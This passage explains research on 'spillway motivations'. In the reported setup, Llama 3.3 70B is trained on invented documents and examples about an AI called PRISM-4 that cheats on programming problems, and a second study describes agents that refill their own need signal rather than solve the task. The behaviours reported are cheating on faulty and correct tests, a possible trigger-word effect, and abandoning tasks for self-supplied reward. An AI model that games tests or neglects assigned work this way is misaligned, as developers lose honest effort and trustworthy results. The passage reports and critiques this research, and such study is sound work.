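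*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, published in May 2026, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4 that has such a want. They then trained it on 200 examples in which PRISM-4, not yet satisfied, cheats on programming problems. Next came reinforcement learning on 93 problems that each had one faulty test, so that only cheating earned full reward. Finally, they gave the model ten new problems and told it that it was satisfied:

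| How the researchers prepared the model | Cheating on the final problems |
|---|---|
| PRISM-4 documents and the 200 examples | About 10% |
| PRISM-4 documents only | About 100% |
| No documents; a general instruction to cheat during training | About 50% at best |
| No documents; an instruction during training on exactly how to cheat | About 0% |

The drop to 10% is large, but it doesn't show that the message satisfied a want. Readers who commented on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* pointed out that the model may have learned to cheat when the prompt contained certain words. One suggested testing the model with the training prompt, changing only the few words indicating whether the model is in training and whether it is satisfied. The published training example supports their suspicion, because PRISM-4 reasons there that it would write an honest solution if it were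 satisfied. The trained model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned the same score.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the models in the last two rows had no preparatory training. Llama had not cheated on these problems under an ordinary prompt, even after many steps of training, so the experiment created a tendency to cheat and then mostly switched it off. This is easier than finding and satisfying a want that arose by accident.

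It also could not test whether a satisfied model tries less hard, because every training problem was faulty and the model gained no useful skill that satisfaction might have weakened. The researchers leave this question for later work. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which received a signal that their needs were met and could refill it themselves. The total reward from the signal was capped, and solving the task would have earned more, but the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. They did worse than agents with no such signal. The cap was not enough to keep them working, but a modest penalty for each refill was. The parallel is loose, since Mallen's payments come from the developer and these agents could refill the signal themselves.
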